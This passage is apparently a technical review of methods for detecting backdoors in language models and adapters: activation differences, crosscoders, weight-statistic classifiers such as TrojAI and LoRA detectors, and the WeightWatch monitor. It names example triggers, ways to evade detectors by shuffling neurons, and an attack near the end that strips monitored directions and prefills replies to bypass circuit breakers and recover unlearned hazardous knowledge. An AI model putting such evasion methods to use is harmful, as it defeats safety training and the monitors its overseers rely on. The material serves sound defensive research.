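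Mahmoud and colleagues had better results with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list, each with its own direction. They compared a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts, found the features that shifted most, and kept five that recurred in at least two of three source backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut attack success by 96 percent on a sentiment backdoor not used in the selection. Suppressing another eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on that sentiment backdoor. On the version made by editing weights, suppressing any single feature cut attack success by at most 42 percent. An auditor who did not know the trigger would have trouble telling which feature to suppress, because measuring the effect requires triggered prompts.

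### With two models and ordinary text

If the base model is available, the auditor can run both models on the same text and subtract the activations. Minder and colleagues built the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on this idea in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The text is generic and has nothing to do with whatever the fine-tuning taught. At each of the first few token positions t, in the middle layer, the method averages the difference over many texts x:

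δₜ = meanₓ [hₜ(suspect, x) − hₜ(base, x)]

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text, because the weight change responds to any activation that partly resembles those from training. The trace may be far too weak to see in one text. If the differences caused by each text's wording are ten times as large as the shift common to all texts, averaging over 10,000 unrelated texts shrinks those differences a hundredfold, to a tenth of the common shift.

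The average is a vector that still needs to be interpreted. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the method, it obtains ranked lists of tokens in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the vector, and Patchscope inserts the vector into a separate prompt and has the model express it in words. The method also generates text by steering the suspect model along the vector. A language-model agent then reads the token lists and the steered text and describes what the fine-tuning was for, and another model grades the description.

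Minder and colleagues tested ADL on models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or keeping a particular word secret. Such fine-tuning affects the model all the time, but a backdoor that changes nothing on ordinary text leaves no trace in the average. When Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised their backdoored models for differing from the base model on clean inputs, the words that reveal the backdoor ranked much lower in ADL's lists.

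Ordinary fine-tuning also causes many harmless changes, and a plain subtraction includes all of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries to remove them by building a closer reference. The auditor trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then compares the two models on other prompts. If the harmless changes carry over to new harmless prompts, they cancel in the subtraction. The hidden behaviour should remain, because the reference would not learn it from the harmless prompts.

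One of the backdoors in these experiments makes a Qwen model quote the villain Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. About 5 percent of its training examples contained the trigger, and others came close to it without activating the backdoor. No single token identifies such a trigger, so a ranked vocabulary would help little. According to a summary of the work, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the remaining difference begins to grow on inputs that approach the trigger without reaching it, and an auditor could follow that growth towards the trigger. This would solve a problem that ADL leaves open. However, the method requires a new training run for every suspect model, and if the trigger appeared among the supposedly harmless prompts, the reference model would learn the backdoor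 too.

Crosscoders are the most elaborate way to compare two sets of activations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. It uses one list of feature strengths fᵢ for each piece of text but gives every feature two directions, one per model:

h(base) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(base)

h(suspect) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(suspect)

A feature direction that has shrunk almost to zero in the base model is evidence, but not proof, that fine-tuning added the feature. The usual training procedure keeps the number of active features small by adding a penalty of fᵢ times the combined length of the two directions. When a concept exists in both models but is weaker in the base, training can reduce this penalty by deleting the base direction, which makes the fit slightly worse and the old concept look new. Training can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, which look like one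 concept lost and another gained. Other sparsity rules reduce these artefacts, but an auditor still has to check an apparently new feature against the base model's activations before concluding that it is new.

A crosscoder also takes a lot of compute to train, because it has to learn thousands of features from two models' activations on a large body of text, and the auditor needs a new one for each pair of models. It can learn only what that text contains. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that sparse autoencoders in general will not learn a backdoor feature unless a sizeable share of the training activations come from the backdoor.

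### Why rare triggers are hard to find

Zhong and Raghunathan use the model poisoned through human feedback to show how the rarity of triggered prompts affects PCA. They took 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless prompt of similar form for each. They then ran PCA on these 626 prompts together with triggered versions of the harmful ones. The two strongest directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when all 313 triggered versions were included, but not when only ten were.

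The variance formula from the image classifiers roughly explains why. In the larger set, a third of the prompts are triggered, so p(1 − p) is 0.22. In the smaller one, ten out of 636 are triggered, so it is 0.015, about 14 times lower, although the trigger moves each activation just as far. For the split between harmful and harmless requests, p(1 − p) is nearly 0.25, since each makes up about half the set. To produce as much variance as that split, the ten triggered prompts would have to lie about four times as far from the rest as harmful requests do from harmless ones. Anthropic's researchers found the trigger with PCA, but their data contained plenty of triggered prompts.

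Detectors also perform worse in use when the concept they look for is rare. Zhong and Raghunathan cite results from AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods recognise a concept in a model's activations. It reports the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items found. A perfect detector scores 1. When half the examples contained the concept, PCA scored 0.695 and sparse autoencoders 0.702. When only 1 percent contained it, PCA scored 0.038 and sparse autoencoders 0.239.

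A mediocre detector would show the same fall as PCA without getting any worse, simply because true cases became rarer. A detector that finds 70 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others has an F1 of 0.70 on a balanced set. Among 100 examples with one true case, it raises about 30 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.045. The sparse autoencoder's figures would fit a more cautious detector, for instance one that finds 56 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others. The two looked equally good on the balanced set, where false alarms lower F1 only a little. A test with as many triggered prompts as clean ones can make a monitor look good even if it would be useless on real traffic, where triggered prompts may be far rarer than one in a hundred.

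An auditor can try to obtain more triggered text, for example by making the suspect model leak memorised poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) do this with a Microsoft scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Alternatively, the auditor can take directions from the weights, which training on the trigger has already changed, however rarely the trigger occurs in the auditor's prompts. In the poisoned-feedback model, one direction from the weight difference cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan needed no triggered prompts to compute that direction, though they presumably needed some to choose it for the illustration from the dozens in each layer.

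## Classifying models as clean or poisoned from weight statistics

An auditor who has only a model's files can still check them for signs of tampering. One family of detectors computes statistics from the weights and compares them with the same statistics from models known to be clean or poisoned, which gives a single score for the whole model. This takes little compute because the detector runs no prompts. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle computes one such statistic for an adapter in under a second on an ordinary processor. That speed matters for screening public repositories, which hold hundreds of thousands of adapters.

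### From a matrix to a score

The auditor first chooses which matrices to measure. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) of only the 21st layer, while Lelle uses all 196 matrices that the adapter changes. If a reference is available, the auditor then computes the weight difference. Otherwise, the auditor has to compute the statistics on the weights themselves, where the much larger effect of ordinary pretraining may hide the effect of the poison.

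Next, the auditor turns each matrix into a few numbers, or features. Many of these describe how evenly the matrix spreads its strength over its singular directions. Suppose one weight difference has the singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has (3, 1, 1, 1). Squaring the values and dividing by their total gives each direction's share of the squared strength. In the first matrix every direction has 25 percent. In the second, the top direction has 9/12, or 75 percent, and the others have 1/12 each. Entropy summarises all the shares p in one number:

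H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is highest when the shares are equal and falls as one direction comes to dominate. It is 1.39 for the first matrix and about 0.84 for the second. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 for the first and about 2.3 for the second.

Definitions vary, so a published value is hard to interpret without its formula. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues divide the singular values by their sum without squaring them first. Calculated this way, the top direction's share in the same example rises only from 25 to 50 percent, and the entropy falls only from 1.39 to 1.24.

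Multiplying all four singular values by ten would not change the shares or the entropy. Auditors measure the size of a change with a norm, most often the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The same multiplication would raise this norm from about 3.5 to 35. Another common feature, kurtosis, is high when a few numbers in a set are far more extreme than the rest.

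Because similar poisoned examples reinforce a single direction, poison should raise the top share and lower the entropy. Repetitive harmless data can do the same, so the detector also needs clean examples.

Computing the singular values of an adapter is quick because the auditor never needs to build the full matrix. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, splits each thin matrix into a part Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and a small square part R:

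B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so ΔW = BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The Q factors rotate vectors without stretching them, so R₁R₂ᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. For a rank-16 adapter, R₁R₂ᵀ is only 16 by 16, even when ΔW is 4,096 by 4,096.

Finally, the auditor fits a classifier to labelled models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five features for each of their four matrices: the top singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top direction's share, the entropy, and the kurtosis of the matrix's entries. That makes 20 numbers per adapter. They rescale each feature by its mean and standard deviation, and then use logistic regression, which multiplies the rescaled features z by learned weights w and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

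s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The detector's threshold is set using a separate group of labelled adapters, a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned one. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the detector would flag any adapter scoring 0.35 or higher. If the benign and poisoned scores overlap, the threshold is instead the value that maximises the share of poisoned adapters caught minus the share of benign adapters flagged.

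The classifier's weights are learned entirely from the labelled examples, so a high score means only that an adapter resembles the poisoned ones in the training set.

### The TrojAI programme's results

The largest public test of these methods is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020 and extended in 2022 to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators tested on models withheld from the teams, and the US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily, and later switched to AUC, which does not measure confidence.

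A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built the most direct version of the pipeline, training standard classifiers, such as random forests, on statistics of the weights. These include the minimum, maximum, mean and median, several norms, the rank, the entropy and the leading singular values. The team computed them either for whole layers or for separate channels within a layer. Per-channel statistics can reveal small local changes that an average over the layer would hide.

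| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15, natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
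| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Five of the seven scores are excellent, but one round's score is a poor guide to another's. In the malware rounds, the same general method scored 0.99 twice and 0.72 once. ICSI's cross-entropy in round 18 is even more worrying, because it was worse than the score of about 0.69 that a detector would get by answering "50 percent" for every model. ICSI still ranked the models better than chance, but an auditor who acted on its probabilities would have been confidently wrong about some of them.

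Comparing neural networks' weights entry by entry is also difficult because the neurons within a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges the weight matrices without changing the function the network computes. An attacker could shuffle neurons this way so that a detector's learned weights line up with the wrong entries. Singular values avoid this problem because reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change them.

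A team at SRI International wanted a classifier that could learn its own features while ignoring the order of the neurons. It started from a general formula for a function of several inputs and required the output to stay the same however someone reorders them. For three inputs, a formula with all terms up to the second power has 13 coefficients. The requirement forces many of these to be equal and leaves only four free:

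f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

The formula depends only on sums over the inputs, so their order does not affect the result. For weight matrices, where both rows and columns can change order, SRI used sums of products of entries that share a row or column. It alternated these sums with ordinary trainable layers to build a deep network. In principle, such a network can learn statistics that nobody specified in advance, but it has many more parameters to fit than a classifier with a few fixed features.

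A simpler TrojAI method, linear weight analysis, uses the weights as features. It rescales them, subtracts a reference model's weights, sorts the numbers within each weight tensor so that the order of the neurons no longer matters, and fits a linear boundary between clean and poisoned models. Sorting also discards information about how the numbers were arranged. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) and another with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0) both sort to 0, 0, 3, 3. The first has singular values (3, 3) and the second has about (4.2, 0), so a measure of how concentrated the singular values are would distinguish them.

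All these methods can overfit, learning incidental patterns in the training models instead of signs of poisoning. A linear classifier with 1,000 features can usually divide 100 training models into any two groups, even if the labels are random, so its success on those models is not evidence that it can detect poisoning. Testing on held-out models solves part of this problem. But if the same people made both sets of models with the same software and attacks, a detector can still score well by learning patterns specific to that setup.

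Larger models make overfitting worse, because they yield more features and so require more labelled examples. Reese and colleagues also suggest that a backdoor is easier to hide in a large model, which can learn it through many tiny weight changes, than in a small network that needs all its capacity for its main task and so has to change some weights substantially. Khilar cites a 2024 paper by Huster and colleagues for the similar observation that models with spare capacity may hide poison well enough to resist weight analysis altogether.

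With the dataset and type of trigger fixed, ICSI found that detection became less accurate as models grew. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the models also differed in architecture, and some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others. Overall, the programme still concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets, and that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". As models grew in the later rounds, searching for the trigger by running the model worked better, although it takes far more computation.

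### Perfect scores on LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters, which have few directions, seem easier to classify. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, an early version of the work by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, reported 97 percent accuracy and under 2 percent false positives on 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The revised detector, which uses 20 features, made no errors on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B or Gemma-2-2B.

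For each base model, the researchers trained a classifier on their labelled collection, then tested it on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters. The benign adapters covered instructions, mathematics, coding and other ordinary tasks. The training data for each poisoned adapter contained one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", in 1, 3 or 5 percent of the examples.

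Zero errors among 50 benign adapters is a good result, but it does not establish a false positive rate of zero. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of benign adapters would still flag none in a sample of 50 about one time in 13. More importantly, the test adapters contained the same two kinds of trigger at the same poisoning rates as the training adapters. The experiment shows that the classifier can recognise new examples of attacks it trained on, which is useful if attackers reuse known methods.

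The best single feature differed by base model. By AUC averaged over the four matrices, it was the top direction's share on Qwen (0.83), the kurtosis of the entries on Llama (0.98) and the entropy on Gemma (0.82). The norm was the weakest feature on all three, at 0.57 to 0.61. The classifier also relied on different matrices in different base models, so an auditor cannot simply copy its learned weights from one base model to another.

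How well clean and poisoned adapters separated also depended on the layer. A score combining several measures of separation was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Changing the adapter's rank made less difference. The main experiments applied LoRA only at layer 21 and ran the detector there. A downloaded adapter may change every layer, and its publisher has no reason to put a backdoor in the layer where the auditor's classifier works best.

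### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a classifier does on an attack that was missing from its training set. The tests used PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Most of the paper's experiments used Llama-2 7B.

Their detector divides each query and value matrix into one block per attention head, a parallel unit within an attention layer. For each block, it records the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including the norm, the entropy and the top direction's share. It does the same for the sum of the query and value changes. With 32 layers of 32 heads each, this gives about 49,000 numbers per adapter, from which the detector selects features for a logistic regression.

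On new adapters with attack types it had seen in training, the detector had an AUC of 0.9986. The researchers then trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. All the adapters in this test classify news articles by topic, but their triggers differ: a fixed sentence, rare tokens, a grammatical pattern or a writing style. The average AUC over the twelve train-test pairs fell to 0.87. The lowest score was 0.60, when the detector was trained on the grammatical pattern and tested on the rare tokens. When trained on the writing style and tested on the grammatical pattern, it still scored 0.996.

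Training on three of the attacks and testing on the fourth gave an average of 0.94. That is much better than the typical single-attack result and about the same as choosing the best single training attack for each test, which an auditor could not do without knowing the answer. But on the grammatical pattern, the detector trained on three attacks scored 0.91, well below the 0.996 from training on the writing style alone.

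The researchers also trained one detector on a wide mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter types, leaving out one attack at a time. In a separate test, they left out AdaLoRA, an adapter type that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training.

| What the researchers left out | AUC when familiar | AUC when left out |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, writing style | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| News topics, rare tokens | 0.999 | 0.941 |
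| News topics, fixed sentence | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| News topics, grammatical pattern | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| Instruction-following, "Alpaca" backdoor | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA adapters | 1.000 | 0.263 |

Every attack looks almost equally easy to detect in the "familiar" column, so those scores do not predict which attacks the detector will miss when they are new to it. The "Alpaca" result is particularly discouraging because the training mixture included another backdoor on the same underlying dataset.

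The AUC of 0.263 means that a random clean AdaLoRA adapter scored higher than a random poisoned one about 74 percent of the time. Reversing the scores would give a usable detector, but an auditor examining a new adapter type could not know to reverse them. This problem did not occur with other adapter types or with unfamiliar ranks. When the researchers left out one rank at a time for a single backdoor, the AUC never fell below 0.96.

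These scores measure only how well the detector ranks adapters. To calculate its accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which nobody screening real uploads would know. They note that anyone using the detector would first have to choose a threshold.

They compared it with two earlier methods. PEFTGuard, the detector that came with PADBench, feeds the raw query and value changes into a neural network. Each rank-256 adapter takes up about 4 gigabytes in that form, so the researchers limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data. PEFTGuard averaged 0.84 on the left-out news attacks, but might have done better with more time. Their detector trained in about half an hour.

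The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged 0.47 on the same attacks, slightly worse than guessing. This is limited evidence against the revised detector, which keeps four matrices separate, because the tested version pools the attention changes of one layer into five features. PADBench contains only two of the four matrices, so the comparison could not fully test the revised detector. Still, the method made no errors on one collection of adapters, while a closely related version did no better than chance on another.

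The most useful features also varied between attacks. The classifier relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis for the rare-token backdoor, but on stable rank, a different measure of concentration, for poisoned AdaLoRA adapters. This may be why detectors transfer unevenly between attacks. If all backdoors shared a single spectral signature, a detector trained on one attack should work on most others.

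### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Lelle provides the clearest evidence on scale. Khilar cites this study, under another title, for a fall in AUC from 1.00 to 0.65. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. The backdoor makes an adapter classify any prompt as harmless if it starts with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time.

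Lelle compared 19 statistics on four clean and 30 poisoned adapters for the 1.5B model. The statistic that best separated the two groups was the standard deviation of the Frobenius norms of the 196 weight differences, with each norm adjusted for the size of its matrix. Every poisoned adapter had a higher value than every clean one, giving an AUC of 1.00, but the lowest poisoned value was only 1 percent above the highest clean value.

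This perfect separation is very unlikely to be luck. If the statistic were unrelated to poisoning, the four clean adapters would have a 1 in 46,376 chance of having the four lowest values. But four clean adapters provide very little evidence about the false positive rate. Even if half of all clean adapters exceeded some threshold, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four fell below it.

Norms were the strongest feature in Lelle's experiment but the weakest in the experiment by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Differences between the clean adapters may explain this. Lelle's were all trained on the same task with the same data, so a small increase in the size of the weight change stands out. The other group's were trained on eight different tasks, which presumably change the weights by quite different amounts and would hide such an increase.

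Lelle overstates the result in concluding that the experiment "decisively" rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. The simplest concentration measures scored close to chance, at 0.52 to 0.64, but the average entropy of the MLP matrices had an AUC of 0.92. Entropy was lower in the poisoned adapters, as one would expect if the poison were concentrated in a few directions.

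Which matrices a detector examines may also matter. Poisoning increased the norms of the MLP matrices by about 2 to 3 percent and those of the attention matrices by at most 1.4 percent. Lelle also ran one poisoned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the MLP's down-projection in four neighbouring layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 73 to 3 percent, while replacing attention's value outputs never brought it below 47 percent. The detectors of Puertolas Merenciano, Pitzalis and their colleagues examine only attention matrices, so they would miss a backdoor confined to the MLP.

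Lelle then repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same task, trigger and settings, using four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC of the best statistic fell to 0.645, which means the poisoned adapter had the higher value in 49 of the 76 pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter. With so few adapters, a useless statistic would do at least that well fairly often. None of the other statistics in Lelle's comparison of the two models reached 0.70.

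With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96 percent of the time on the 7B model, compared with 31 percent on the smaller one. But the average value of the statistic for those poisoned 7B adapters was the same as for clean ones, to three digits.

On the 7B model, random variation between training runs hid the effect of the poison. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. Every 7B adapter with seed 1 had a lower value than every 7B adapter with seed 42, whether or not it was poisoned. On the 1.5B model, the average shift from poisoning was about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the 7B model it was only a quarter, because the shift was much smaller and the clean adapters varied more. Training more clean adapters would give a better estimate of this variation but would not reduce it.

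Thresholds transferred even less well than the statistic. All the 7B values lay far below the threshold from the 1.5B model, so using it would have classified every adapter as clean. Thresholds also failed to transfer within the 1.5B model when Lelle changed the adapter's rank. The statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, but the rank-16 threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Since an adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank, an auditor could set a separate threshold for each rank.

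Size may not be the whole explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, the statistic that worked very well on the 1.5B model scored only 0.56. Lelle found four other statistics that perfectly separated the clean Llama adapters from the poisoned ones, but there were only three of each. With groups that small, a useless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so finding four that do so among 19 candidates is weak evidence.

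As an alternative, Lelle ran the adapters on prompts with a range of possible triggers. In a small test, a threshold set on the 1.5B model flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters and passed the one clean adapter. But the prompts included other RFC references, which an auditor would have had to think of. When Lelle removed those references on the 1.5B model, the test missed six poisoned adapters, all of which the weight statistic caught. The two methods would therefore work well together on the smaller model, but the weight statistic added nothing on the 7B model.

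At least one weight classifier works on 7-billion-parameter models. Pitzalis and colleagues scored above 0.99 on familiar attacks with Llama-2 7B and 13B. Their adapters carried different backdoors from Lelle's, so the results are not directly comparable. Their classifier also used far more information, combining many features and training on hundreds of labelled adapters, whereas Lelle judged one statistic at a time against four clean examples. Each new base model would need its own labelled collection.

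## Watching a running model along the directions of its weight change

WeightWatch, the monitor presented in Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights*, needs only the base model and ordinary traffic, whereas a weight classifier has to learn from labelled poisoned models. WeightWatch's directions come from the weights, so they do not get weaker when triggered prompts are rare.

### From the weight difference to an alarm

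WeightWatch applies SVD to the weight difference of each layer's two writing matrices and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each. A behaviour that fine-tuning taught strongly should push the residual stream along one of these directions whenever it is active. The monitor ignores the input directions and the strengths after this point. It measures only the cosine similarity between each token's activation a and each output direction u, which has length one:

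c = (a·u) / ‖a‖

For each direction, the monitor keeps the lowest and highest values of c seen in normal traffic. It needs both because SVD does not fix the sign of a direction, so a backdoor may appear as an unusually low value instead of a high one. The monitor flags a new message if the value of c at any token falls outside this range by more than 0.01.

Monitoring a direction doesn't require knowing what it means. Suppose its values range from −0.06 to 0.09 over thousands of ordinary conversations. A message with a token at 0.095 passes because it is within the margin allowed above that range, but a message with a token at 0.31 is flagged.

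Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's because they found that models react differently to the two. They leave out the last three layers to avoid numerical problems. The extra computation is small. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 residual dimensions, 40 directions per layer take about 5 million multiplications per token, compared with about 7 billion to run the model.

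The operator can reject a flagged message or let the model answer it with the suspicious component removed:

a′ = a − (a·u)u

Removing the direction u = (1, 0) from the vector a = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Once a direction sets off the alarm, the monitor keeps removing it at every later token of the reply.

In the published algorithm, a flagged message also widens the range of values treated as normal. The first message with a trigger would be flagged, but the next might pass because the range now includes similar values. An operator would do better to keep flagged messages out of the update until somebody has reviewed them.

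### How many false alarms to expect

The false positive rate has a simple upper bound. Take one direction and n conversations, the last of which is new. If all n come from the same kind of traffic, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability 1/n. The same is true of the lowest value, which gives 2/n for one direction. With t directions, the chance that the new conversation breaks at least one range is at most the sum:

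false positive rate ≤ 2t/n

With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, t is 1,280 and the bound is 2,560/n. The bound is uninformative for a newly installed monitor, because it doesn't drop below 100 percent until after 2,560 conversations. It falls to 1 percent only after 256,000.

The measured false-positive rates are much lower than the bound. For their backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations, two-thirds from WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations) and the rest from UltraChat (synthetic ones). They set the ranges on the first 45,000 and measured false positives on the other 5,000. The bound for 45,000 conversations is 5.7 percent, but the average rates in their nine set-ups were between 0.20 and 0.70 percent.

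Much of the gap probably arises because the bound adds up the directions as if each raised separate alarms. An odd conversation, perhaps in a rare language, may break 50 ranges at once, and the bound counts 50 alarms where the operator sees one. The 0.01 margin also prevents some alarms. On Llama 3.1 8B, the flag rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as more conversations came in, which is the shape the bound predicts.

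The bound no longer holds if the traffic changes, for instance when a service opens in a new country. Two of the tests give some idea of the effect. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions unlike the calibration chats, average false positive rates stayed between 0.07 and 0.39 percent. On 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of conversations, they were usually below 1 percent but reached 1.3 percent for one model.

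### Planted backdoors

The backdoors in the main tests make a Llama-2 7B model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Zhong and Raghunathan checked for a flag after the model had read the prompt but before it wrote anything, and again after it had finished its answer.

| Training | Trigger | Prompts flagged (%) | Completions flagged (%) | False positives, held-out chats (%) |
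|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.27 | 66.67 | 0.24 |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100 | 100 | 0.59 |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.06 | 93.33 | 0.60 |
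| PPO with poisoned feedback | One rare string | 99.74 | 99.81 | 0.70 |

In eight of the nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered completions. It usually flagged them before the model had written a word, so the operator could have blocked the whole answer.

The exception is the adapter with three alternative triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the calibration conversations, in which "2024" and "OpenAI" are common, so the ranges already included their effect. When they trained another adapter with three rare words as triggers, the share of prompts flagged rose from 27 to 53 percent, but the share of completions flagged rose only from 67 to 70 percent. Common words therefore seem to explain only part of the failure. The replacement adapter was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear, but its result is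 still far below those of the other set-ups.

The other shortfall among the full fine-tunes is less worrying, because the misses came from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that predate the mature backdoor. Each of those rows averages 15 checkpoints from three training runs with different trigger words. The backdoors matured at around step 250. With two alternative triggers, the monitor missed some prompts at steps 100 and 200 but flagged every one from step 300 onwards.

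With the other two kinds of trigger, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt even at step 100, well before the backdoor had matured. Some of these directions may therefore reflect an unusual word in the training data and not the harmful behaviour attached to it. A control model would help to settle this. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to evaluate such comparisons between models against controls, but they did not test the WeightWatch monitor. This uncertainty is acceptable for an operator who only wants to block strange messages, but it means an auditor can't treat a flag as proof of tampering.

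Measuring only the size of the activation change, without its direction, works much worse. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on the five PPO models. They ran each prompt through both the suspect model and its base model, and flagged the prompt if the activations differed by an unusual amount. With the threshold set for 2 percent false positives, this caught 97 percent of triggered prompts on one model but only 12 percent on another. It also flagged between 39 and 85 percent of harmful requests that had no trigger. The human feedback had trained these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and separate directions can distinguish these two effects while a single measure of size cannot.

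The same test included BEAT, a detector that examines only the model's answers. A backdoored model stops refusing a harmful request when a triggered message is attached to it, and BEAT looks for this change. At a 2 percent false positive rate, BEAT caught at most 32 percent of triggered prompts on any of the five models. Harmless instructions can have the same effect as a trigger. For example, if a user's message asks for a summary of the passage above, the model may summarise the harmful request instead of refusing it. BEAT's original evaluation used 100 short prompts, which contained fewer such cases than the mixed conversations in this test.

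### Models trained to forget

When developers train a model to forget a topic, the weight difference should contain traces of that topic. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three unlearned models by asking them about the erased topics. They set the ranges using about 30,000 UltraChat conversations, after filtering out any that touched on those topics.

The monitor flagged 91 percent of completions from a Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 95.42 percent from a Llama-3 model with "circuit breakers", which make it produce nonsense when asked for harmful content. It flagged 36.21 percent from Zephyr-RMU, which was trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It wrongly flagged at most 1.79 percent of ordinary conversations.

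Removing the flagged directions restored some of the erased knowledge. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2. With the normal ranges, removal raised it to 39.7, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Zhong and Raghunathan report a recovery of 77 percent, to 56.2, but only with narrower ranges that flag 8.54 percent of ordinary conversations. Knowledge was harder to recover from the Harry Potter model. When they asked it about the spider Aragog, it named the right series but gave R.L. Stine as the author.

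An attacker who has both sets of weights could use the same directions to find and disable safety training. Zhong and Raghunathan attacked the circuit-breaker model by starting its answer with a sentence agreeing to help. This never worked on its own, but it succeeded on 82 percent of harmful requests when they also removed the flagged directions.

### Auditing public models by reading their extremes

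The same measurements can also help an auditor learn what fine-tuning taught a model. The auditor runs a large set of conversations through the model and reads those with the highest and lowest values along each direction. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the Harry Potter model, about 1.8 percent of the extreme conversations mentioned Harry Potter by name, compared with at most 0.1 percent for five other models. An auditor reading them in random order would find the first mention after about 55 conversations, but might not realise it mattered without comparing the results with those for other models.

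They then ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each end of each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 ten of the 30 most extreme conversations and asked for a summary of at most ten words. Then they searched the summaries for keywords.

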